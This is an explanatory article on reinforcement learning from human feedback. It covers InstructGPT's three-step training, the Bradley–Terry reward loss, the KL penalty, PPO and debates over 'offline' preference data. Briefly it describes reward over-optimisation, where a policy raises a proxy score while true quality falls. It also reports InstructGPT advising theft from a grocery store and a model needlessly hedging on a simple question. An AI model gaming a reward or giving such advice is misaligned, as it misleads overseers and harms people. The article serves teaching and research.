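# Reinforcement learning from human feedback with offline preference data

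## Language models as policies and human comparisons as training data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system so that it collects more reward, a number that measures how well it did. For many tasks, such as giving a helpful answer or writing a good summary, nobody can write a formula for the reward. RLHF instead fits a second model to people's preferences between pairs of behaviours and uses that model's score as the reward.

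The modern form of the method dates from 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between short video clips (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*). Researchers applied it to text in 2019, and in 2022 Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to make a language model follow written instructions in general (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

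Developers now combine RLHF with other kinds of training, including reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) assigns RLHF to tasks that have no such check, where success means producing what people prefer.

### From predicting text to answering

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point in a passage it gives every possible next token a probability. The product of these probabilities along the passage is the probability of the whole:

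P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, developers adjust the model to give high probability to a very large collection of existing text, mostly web pages. The model writes by repeatedly drawing a token from its probabilities for the next token and appending it to the text.

This objective makes no reference to a user. On a web page, a question may be followed by an answer, more questions or something else. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a version of the same model with further training, replied in two sentences with the name and the dates of both terms.

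Ouyang and colleagues show the same thing in GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model of 2020. They asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, and it produced three more requests for stories. They asked what a list in a piece of code was for, and it produced four multiple-choice options without choosing one. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the behavior, but they did not select among the outputs. Both outputs are reasonable continuations of a web page. GPT-3 answered the code question in about half of its attempts, so lack of ability was not the main problem.

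Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest remedy. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and developers continue training the model on these demonstrations. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it normally leaves out the prompt's tokens so that the model learns to write answers rather than predict questions. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior quickly. In an exercise that accompanies Lambert's book, a one-billion-parameter base model at first rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred training steps it answers concisely and stops.

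A demonstration gives the model one acceptable answer, token by token, but no information about how much worse a different answer would have been or which of the model's own behaviors should change. Someone must also be able to write the demonstration. Lambert contrasts imitation with RLHF, which works on whole responses and supplies negative examples as well as positive ones.

### Policy, reward and KL divergence

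To apply reinforcement learning to text, developers treat the language model they are training as a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Given a prompt x, the policy π(y | x) assigns a probability to each possible response y. The reward r(x, y) is a single number assigned to a response to a given prompt. Training makes high-reward responses more probable and low-reward responses less probable.

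The policy starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model. Developers keep a second copy frozen, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it. They do so because the reward is only a stand-in for what people want, and a policy that pursues it without restraint can end up with responses that score well and serve nobody. The usual measure of how far the policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

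D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) × log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and that the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. After some training the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. With natural logarithms the divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368.

For an unchanged policy it would be zero. Now suppose instead that the reference model had given A a probability of only 0.01. The same policy would then have a divergence of about 3.82, ten times as much, because it has come to favour a response that the reference model almost never produced. (The measure is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Exchanging the two models in the first case gives 0.511.)

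A real model has too many possible responses to sum over, so training code samples responses from the policy and averages the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. The code multiplies this average by a constant, β, to get the KL penalty, which it subtracts from the reward. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a small β lets it move further away to increase reward.

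### Why people compare responses

All this requires a reward, which has to come from people. In RLHF, people mostly provide comparisons. A labeller, usually a paid contractor, reads two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. Labellers could instead write more demonstrations or score each response.

One reason to train on human comparisons is that people can often recognise what they cannot produce. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. That would be hard to demonstrate with such a body or to reward with a formula, but a person can easily tell which of two clips looks more like a backflip. The training took 900 queries and less than an hour of human time. The gap between judging and producing is smaller for text, but many people who could not write a good poem can still choose the better of two.

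The argument against scores is that people give them inconsistently. Christiano and colleagues found consistent comparisons much easier to obtain than consistent scores, which fits the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 observation that people discriminate between two stimuli more reliably than they assign a value to one. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgement, shows that part of the inconsistency comes from how people use the scale. Annotators' average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores at the ends of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. Two people could agree entirely on the order of the items and still give them very different scores. Comparisons avoid this problem, but they improved agreement only modestly. Individual annotators' rankings correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared items,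 and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they scored them.

A larger difference appears in expert work. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model carried out 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and practising lawyers either scored the results against a list of criteria or chose between pairs. The comparisons recovered the intended order far better than the scores did, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150, and took less than half the time. The gap was much smaller for individual judgements (a win rate of 0.669 against 0.542), so a good part of the advantage probably comes from pooling many noisy choices. The researchers' prompts were meant to produce the intended order, which may not match the true order of legal quality.

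The preference a labeller expresses depends in part on how the question is asked, so a comparison does not simply record a preference the labeller already had. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both scores and comparisons for the same responses, ranked the responses by score, and found that the ranking disagreed with the comparisons in 58% of cases for human labellers. That figure overstates the conflict because labellers could also call two responses equal, so giving both a 6 and then picking one counts as a disagreement. But some of the conflict was substantive, since in certain pairs people gave the denser response the higher score and then chose the more accurate one when they saw the two together.

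A bare choice between two responses also does not show how much better the chosen one is, or whether it is any good. Lambert points out that both responses may be wrong, and the labeller will still pick one.

### Intent, preference and score

What a labeller prefers on reading a prompt can differ from what the user intends, and the reward model's prediction can differ from what the labeller prefers. Discussions of RLHF often treat all three as the same.

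A user who types "Explain inflation in two paragraphs" may be a teacher preparing a lesson for twelve-year-olds or an economics student revising for an examination, and the best response differs accordingly. The labeller sees only the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers, about 40 contractors, to infer the user's intent as best they could and to skip very unclear prompts, and they acknowledge that labellers could misread the intent. The labellers also followed the researchers' instructions, which put helpfulness to the user first for the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluations. The same labeller could therefore properly prefer one response when labelling training data and the other in the final evaluations.

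Labellers also disagree with one another. Those who produced the training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed about 73% of the time. Experts disagree too. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Agreement was highest on law and regulation and lowest on the arts.

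Developers train a reward model on the comparisons to score any response, including responses that no labeller has seen. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers who had supplied training data, and 69.6% of those made by other labellers.

These figures do not show that the reward models are near-perfect, even though the labellers themselves agreed only 73% of the time. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats the rate of human agreement as a practical upper bound for a model trained on such labels, but a model can exceed that rate. Suppose that on every pair 83% of labellers favour the same side. Two labellers drawn at random will then agree about 72% of the time (0.83² + 0.17²), while a model that always predicts the majority's choice will match a random labeller 83% of the time.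 A reward model can therefore equal the human agreement rate and still make mistakes beyond those caused by noise in its data.

A small failure in the model that Ouyang and colleagues trained shows how gaps between the user's intent, the labeller's preference and the reward score can add up. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, and listed the factors involved. The user presumably wants to hear that the pumpkin explodes. The researchers suspect that their instructions to reward humility about what one knows were partly responsible. Labellers may have favoured hedged responses, the reward model may have learned to score such responses highly, and the policy may then have hedged on a question that didn't call for it. If so, each stage worked roughly as designed. The policy trains on the score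 alone, and a higher score indicates a better response only to the extent that the score matches the labeller's preference and that preference matches the user's intent.

### One step or many

There remains the question of how far ahead the reward looks. In a standard reinforcement learning problem an action changes the situation in which the next action takes place. Lambert's example is a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the action helps to determine the next temperature. The aim is a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards over T steps,

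E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + … + γ^{T−1} r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) ],

where s is the state, a the action and γ a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A policy that maximises this sum may accept a poor reward now for the sake of better ones later.

RLHF for language models normally drops this structure. Ouyang and colleagues describe their set-up as a "bandit environment", in which the policy receives a prompt, gives one response and receives one reward, and the episode ends. The next prompt comes from a stored collection and does not depend on the last response. Apart from the KL penalty, the objective is to maximise E[ r(x, y) ]. A response consists of many tokens, each of which affects those after it, but the method treats the whole string as a single action. The prompt may contain earlier turns of a conversation, but not anything the user does after the response.

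Suppose a user says only that a program keeps crashing and asks for a fix. One response guesses confidently at a cause. Another asks for the error message, which leads to a working program two turns later. In a many-step problem, the question can receive credit for the eventual fix, whereas in the one-step problem it receives only the score the reward model gives for asking a question instead of answering. A thoughtful labeller may well predict that asking will work better and choose that response, but the data contain no evidence of whether the prediction was correct.

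In the 2017 system, Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons of new clips while the agent trained, and the agent maximised predicted reward summed over many steps. The version that became standard for language models kept the learned reward, but developers collect most of the comparisons before the final policy exists, and the reward covers only a single response. Both changes make training simpler, but they also have drawbacks.

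## How Ouyang et al. turn comparisons into a trained model

Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 in three steps. First, labellers wrote demonstrations, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Labellers then ranked responses to further prompts, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to adjust the fine-tuned model so that its responses earned higher scores from the reward model. They named the result InstructGPT and built versions with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Lambert writes that this three-step method was the widely accepted way to train a model after pretraining when ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

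### The prompts and the demonstrations

Each step had its own set of training prompts.

| Step | Prompts | Written by labellers | Sent by customers | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | One written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

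Labellers wrote most of the prompts for the first step because customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions. OpenAI then put a first model, trained on demonstrations, on its Playground, a web page for trying out models. Users there supplied most of the later prompts. The researchers took at most 200 prompts from each user and put no user in both the training and test sets. Nearly half of the prompts (46%) were requests to generate text, such as a story or an advertisement. Classification and question answering, the focus of academic benchmarks, made up about 18%. Over 96% of the data was in English.

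The researchers hired about 40 labellers through Upwork and Scale AI, two firms that supply contract workers, after a screening test. They checked how often candidates agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which responses were better, and how well candidates answered delicate prompts. They also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers went through the demonstrations 16 times. The model's loss on demonstrations it had not seen stopped improving after one pass, which is usually a reason to stop training. But further passes raised both the reward model's score and people's ratings, so the researchers chose the final supervised model by its reward score. This model served as the baseline in their evaluations. For reinforcement learning, they used a slightly different reference model, trained for two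 passes with some pretraining text mixed in.

### From rankings to scores

To collect comparisons quickly, Ouyang et al. showed labellers between four and nine responses to the same prompt, most of them from supervised models. A labeller rated each response from 1 to 7 and then ranked them, with ties allowed. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. The researchers dropped the tied pairs and trained the reward model on the rest.

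A pair shows only which response won, while reinforcement learning needs a number for each response. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects the two. It assumes that each response i has a hidden score r_i and that people choose i over j with probability

P(i beats j) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j)).

Dividing the top and the bottom by exp(r_i) gives

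P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))) = σ(r_i − r_j),

where σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If i leads by 1, it is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731, so people choose i about 73% of the time. A lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the amount added can even vary from prompt to prompt. Labellers never compare responses to different prompts, so the data cannot establish that a poem with a score of 3 is better than a tax answer with a score of 1. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting all scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0.

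The model also assumes that people's preferences fit on a single scale, which rules out cycles in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If 73% choose A over B and 73% choose B over C, the model implies that 88% will choose A over C, even if the actual share is different. It also doesn't distinguish uncertainty from disagreement. A 73% preference may mean that every labeller is somewhat unsure, or that 73% of labellers firmly prefer one response and 27% the other. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well in RLHF.

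### Fitting the reward model

The reward model was itself a language model, a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 whose last layer the researchers had replaced with one that outputs a single number. It reads a prompt x and a response y and returns a score r(x, y). For a pair in which the labeller preferred y_w to y_l, the loss is

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ),

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the labeller's actual choice. If the reward model puts the preferred response ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the two equally the loss is 0.69, and if it puts the wrong response ahead by 1 the loss is 1.31. Training lowers the loss by moving the two scores apart in the right direction. The strength of the push equals the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome, which is 0.27 in the first of these cases and 0.73 in the last. Pairs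 that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore hardly affect it.

For a prompt with K responses, the researchers averaged this loss over all the pairs:

loss = −[ 1 / (K(K − 1)/2) ] × Σ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ).

Ouyang et al. processed all the pairs from one prompt together, as a single element of a training batch. They had first tried shuffling the pairs from all prompts together, but the reward model overfitted in a single pass, which means it began to memorise its training data instead of learning something that applied to new responses. With nine responses to a prompt, each response occurs in eight pairs, so in the shuffled data it could contribute to eight separate adjustments of the model. The pairs also contain overlapping information. The six comparisons among four responses could come out in 2⁶ = 64 ways if they were independent, but four responses have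 only 24 possible orders, so a labeller's choices on some pairs often determine the others.

Keeping a prompt's pairs together means that each response contributes to only one adjustment per pass. It also takes less computation, since the model can score nine responses once each and compare the scores instead of processing 36 pairs separately. Averaging over the pairs gives each prompt the same weight, however many responses the labeller ranked. Ouyang et al. report that the change stopped the overfitting and made the reward model much more accurate on held-out data. They still limited training to one pass, because further passes quickly made the model worse.

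Ouyang et al. used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable and reinforcement learning with it would have required much more compute.

### The training objective

In the last step, training adjusts the policy π to maximise

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ].

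The first average runs over customer prompts x and responses y that the policy itself writes. It contains the reward model's score and the KL penalty, which is meant to limit over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while true quality falls. The second average runs over passages z from GPT-3's pretraining data. As in pretraining, it rewards the policy for giving high probability to ordinary text, so that the policy keeps abilities that customer prompts do not exercise. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. (This γ is not the discount factor, which has the same symbol.) They also trained versions without the pretraining term (γ = 0).

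Even a β of 0.02 can still matter because the log ratio is summed over all the tokens in a response. To cancel a one-point gain in score, the log ratio would have to reach 50. In a 200-token response, that is 0.25 per token, which means the policy makes each token about 1.28 times as probable, on average, as the reference model does. Ouyang et al. also tested other values by having people rate the results. Values of 0 and 2 both did badly, and the best were around 0.01 to 0.02.

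### How PPO changes the policy

Ordinary training finds the slope of the loss by working back through every calculation that produced it. That does not work here, because the policy produces a response by drawing discrete tokens, and the score does not vary smoothly with the draw. Reinforcement learning instead samples responses and makes the good ones more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced for simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017).

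1. The policy writes a response to each of 512 prompts from the stored collection, sampling from its current probabilities.
2. The reward model scores each complete response, and the code subtracts the KL penalty token by token.
3. A value model, which begins as a copy of the reward model, estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. The code compares these estimates with what followed. The result is the token's advantage, which is positive if the response turned out better than expected from that point and negative if it turned out worse.
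4. The code divides the batch into eight groups of 64 responses and adjusts the policy once for each group, raising the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowering the probability of tokens with a negative one. It also corrects the value model's estimates.
5. The code discards the responses, and the updated policy writes new ones.

InstructGPT's policy generated 256,000 responses over about 500 rounds of training, or about eight per prompt. No person read them during training.

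PPO's particular contribution is a limit on the fourth step. Let ρ be the ratio of a token's new probability to the probability it had when the policy wrote the response, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ),

where clip holds ρ between the two bounds and ε is usually 0.2, the value that Ouyang and colleagues chose. Suppose that a token had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage. Raising the probability to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further brings no more gain, so the push stops. For a token with a negative advantage, the push stops at 0.08. If an adjustment has moved a good token the wrong way, say from 0.10 to 0.05, the minimum selects the unclipped term and the push to restore it remains.

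The limit matters because the advantages describe responses from the policy at the start of the round and become less reliable as the policy changes. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the algorithm on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty instead averaged 0.74. With no limit, the average was −0.39, largely because training went badly wrong on one task.

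In InstructGPT, the clip limits how far the policy moves in each round from the policy that generated that round's batch. These small moves could still add up to any distance over the whole of training, so the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model.

The procedure is cumbersome. As *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) points out, it needs four models at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. It can also be unstable. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the two smaller policies without the pretraining term, every run with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) above about 0.000008 diverged. Training the largest InstructGPT still took much less computation than pretraining GPT-3, at 60 petaflop/s-days compared with 3,640. One petaflop/s-day is the computation a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second.

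### The best policy for a given reward

Without the pretraining term, and for a policy flexible enough to take on any set of probabilities, the objective has an exact solution. Rafailov and colleagues set out the proof, which takes only a few lines. For a given prompt, the aim is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ],

where the policy π writes y. Dividing by −β turns this into minimising

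E[ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − r(x, y)/β ].

Now define a new set of probabilities by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling so that they sum to 1:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y)/β ).

Taking logarithms shows that log π_ref + r/β = log π* + log Z. Putting this into the expression to be minimised leaves

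E[ log( π(y | x) / π*(y | x) ) ] − log Z(x) = D_KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x).

Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore π*, which gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β).

The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, through work in control theory and reinforcement learning in the 2000s, and notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

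Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the reward model gives scores of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1 the products are

0.5 × e⁰ = 0.50, 0.3 × e¹ = 0.82 and 0.2 × e² = 1.48.

They sum to 2.79, and dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The table shows what happens for smaller values of β.

| | Response A (score 0) | Response B (score 1) | Response C (score 2) | Average score | KL divergence |
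|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as β approaches 0, the policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response that the reference model can produce. A response with a reference probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its score, but a rare response with a high enough score can become the policy's most likely response. If the example had a fourth response with a reference probability of 0.0001 and a score of 5, the best policy would give it a probability of about 0.5% at β = 1, about 14% at β = 0.5, and about 99% at β = 0.25. If that high score were a reward model error, a small β would make the policy usually produce a response that the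 reference model almost never produces.

The solution also shows what becomes of the labellers' preferences. For any two responses a and b,

π*(a | x) / π*(b | x) = [ π_ref(a | x) / π_ref(b | x) ] × exp( (r_a − r_b)/β ).

Again, only the difference between the scores matters, so the reward model's arbitrary zero point doesn't affect the best policy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, exp(r_a − r_b) is the odds that labellers choose a over b, so at β = 1 the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds by the labellers' odds. If labellers prefer a 73% of the time and the reference model produced a and b equally often, the policy will also choose a over b 73% of the time. At β = 0.5 it squares the labellers' odds, so 73% becomes 88%. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02 it raises them to the fiftieth power, so it almost always chooses the response that a modest majority of labellers prefer.

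InstructGPT probably did not completely replace the minority's choice with the majority's, because its training stopped after a set number of responses, the pretraining term worked against the reward, and PPO only approximates the best policy. Still, the method does not reproduce the spread of opinion among labellers, and the harder it optimises, the more the majority's choice displaces the minority's.

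### What the method achieved in 2022

The main evaluation used prompts from customers whose data was left out of training. Labellers compared each model's responses with those of the 175-billion-parameter supervised model and also rated them from 1 to 7. They preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In a direct comparison of the 175-billion-parameter versions, labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time (± 3 points). GPT-3 did better when its prompt began with examples of instructions and good answers, but labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time (± 4 points).

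Labellers' preference for the small InstructGPT over GPT-3 reflects how well each model responded to requests. It does not show that the small model knew more or reasoned better, since GPT-3 often continued a prompt instead of answering it. The supervised model is a better baseline for measuring what training on comparisons added, because it had already learned from demonstrations. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to it about 73% of the time.

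The researchers checked for two possible biases in this design. Customers had written the test prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, which could put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the researchers repeated the evaluation with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results hardly changed. The judges might also have favoured a model trained on their own preferences, so the researchers hired other labellers who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test. These labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original judges did.

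InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3, but the gains were uneven. It made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, in tasks where the response should use only information from the prompt, such as summarising. The researchers also tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They first reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, they claimed only that it did so more often, and thanked two of the benchmark's creators for pointing out that the automatic scoring had overstated the gains. The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse on this benchmark than a GPT-3 of the same size. InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. For example, it offered several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating.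 The researchers attributed this tendency to a shortage of prompts with false premises in the training data.

Bias changed little between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Ouyang et al. measured it on two sets of paired sentences that differ in, for example, the gender of a pronoun. A model scores 1 if it divides its probability evenly between the two sentences. On one set, Winogender, the largest GPT-3 scored 0.735 and the largest InstructGPT 0.737. When the prompt asked for respectful and unbiased language, GPT-3 rose to 0.796 and InstructGPT fell to 0.696, which counts as more bias. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT did produce toxic text about 25% less often than GPT-3. This advantage disappeared without the request, and InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be offensive. These toxicity results are consistent with a model that has become better at doing what the prompt asks.

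Reinforcement learning also damaged some existing abilities. The table shows how the 175-billion-parameter models scored on four public benchmarks when the prompt included worked examples. Higher scores are better.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised model | RLHF without the pretraining term | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
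| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The pretraining term repaired most of the damage, and labellers liked the responses about as much with it as without it. The repair was less complete when the prompt contained no worked examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP and InstructGPT scored 15.2. Most of that loss was already present in the supervised model, which scored 15.8 before reinforcement learning.

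A stronger KL penalty did not restore performance as well as the pretraining term did. The researchers tested this on the smallest model by raising β to 2, a hundred times its normal value, and measuring divergence from the original GPT-3. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to responses to customer prompts, so it does little to preserve the model's behavior on other kinds of text, whereas the pretraining term trains the model on such text directly.

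InstructGPT's recipe is small by current standards. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million each of demonstrations and preference pairs, then added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Lambert reports that by 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models, sometimes more than ten, and combining their skills in a single final model. The reward model loss and the KL-regularised objective remain the standard starting point for learning from preferences.

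### Whose intent

Ouyang et al. say they aim to align language models with user intent, but their evidence depends on how well labellers represented users.

Labellers hired only for evaluation agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, slightly more than the 72.6% among those who supplied training data. Most comparisons in the training data had only one labeller each, so the researchers could not tell which prompts labellers disagreed on. A reward model trained on such data learns something like an average preference. Ouyang and colleagues doubt that the average is always the right target, and suggest that if a text mainly affects a minority group, the preferences of labellers from that group might deserve more weight.

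To test whether the reward model had learned only the habits of particular labellers, the researchers divided the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. Accuracy was 72.4% on the labellers used in training and 69.6% on those left out, which is good evidence that the model generalises to other labellers in this workforce. All five groups had passed the same screening and worked from the same instructions, so we can learn little from the test about people who differ from them. Of the 19 labellers who answered a survey, three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%).

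Ouyang et al. state that their procedure aligns GPT-3 to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)" and not to human values more broadly. They include researchers because they wrote the labelling instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. The instructions visibly affected the model's answers. When labelling training data, labellers put helpfulness to the user ahead of harmlessness, and when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT suggested switching bar codes and bribing an employee.

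Customers also shaped the result, because their prompts determined what the model was trained to respond to. For most of the project, OpenAI chose users from a waiting list that started with its own employees, which biased the group towards those employees' networks. Many customers were building products for other people, who would read the responses. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants a model that keeps people on a platform as long as possible, which may not be what those people want. Labellers could not see where a response would be used.

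## What is offline: the labels, the sampled responses, or both

InstructGPT's policy wrote 256,000 new responses during reinforcement learning, and no human judged them. Some researchers call this kind of training online because the policy writes new responses as it trains, while others call it offline because the human judgements were collected beforehand. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, notes that the field has no agreed definition of either term.

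The distinction matters in practice because new responses require computing time and new judgements require human time, so a developer can often get one but not the other. New responses and new judgements may also solve different problems.

### Why the word has two meanings

In older work on reinforcement learning, "offline" describes a learner that may not act and must learn only from a fixed log of an earlier policy's situations, actions and rewards, as Sun explains in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023). A robot arm that learns this way cannot find out what position it would have reached, or what reward it would have received, if it had moved differently. Both would come from acting in the physical world, so the word "offline" did not need to distinguish between them.

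For a language model, the next state is the text so far plus one more token. Sun points out that the rule for getting from one state to the next is therefore already known. During training, the model can write as many new responses as the developer will pay for, even without access to people, but it cannot supply people's opinions of them.

Labels are offline if people made all the comparisons before the policy's training began and add none while it runs. Labels are fresh if people compare responses from the current policy during training and the developer trains on the results. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) states the difference formally. Let x be a prompt, π₀ the starting policy and π_t the policy fitted to the labels from the first t − 1 rounds. The responses that labellers compare come from

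- π₀(· | x) throughout, if the labels are offline;
- π_t(· | x) in round t, if the labels are fresh.

Unlike with offline labels, what the model learns from fresh labels affects which responses people judge, because each round's labels change the policy that writes the next round's responses.

The source of the policy's training responses is a separate matter. Responses are stored if they existed before training and stay the same as the policy changes. Sampling is on-policy if the current policy generates the responses shortly before each update, regardless of who or what scores them. Some delay is allowed. In InstructGPT's training, the last group of responses in each batch came from the policy as it was seven updates earlier, and Sun describes PPO's data as "(almost) on-policy" because of such delays.

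### Why authors classify InstructGPT differently

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used responses sampled from the current policy, but no new human labels during a training run. Most of the comparisons used to train the reward model were between responses from supervised models, and some came from PPO policies. Ouyang and colleagues say that, between runs, developers can collect comparisons on the current best policy, use them to train a new reward model and then a new policy, and repeat this process indefinitely.

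Papers that define "offline" by the labels apply the term to the work of Ouyang and colleagues. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) lists that work as offline because of how the researchers gathered data for the reward model. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026) cites it as an example of the offline setting, although the paper's proofs assume that every response comes from a single reference policy, which simplifies what Ouyang and colleagues did. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "offline PPO", which sounds like a contradiction to anyone who defines "offline" by the responses. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) also goes by the labels, and calls RLHF online only if developers can collect more preference data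 during training.

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) goes by the responses and calls the original form of RLHF online because it trains on samples from the current policy. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* also classifies it as online, but for a different reason. The survey calls feedback online if it comes from the environment in real time, and it counts the reward model's score as feedback from the environment. It notes the objection that a fixed reward model cannot consistently represent the environment, but sets this aside for simplicity.

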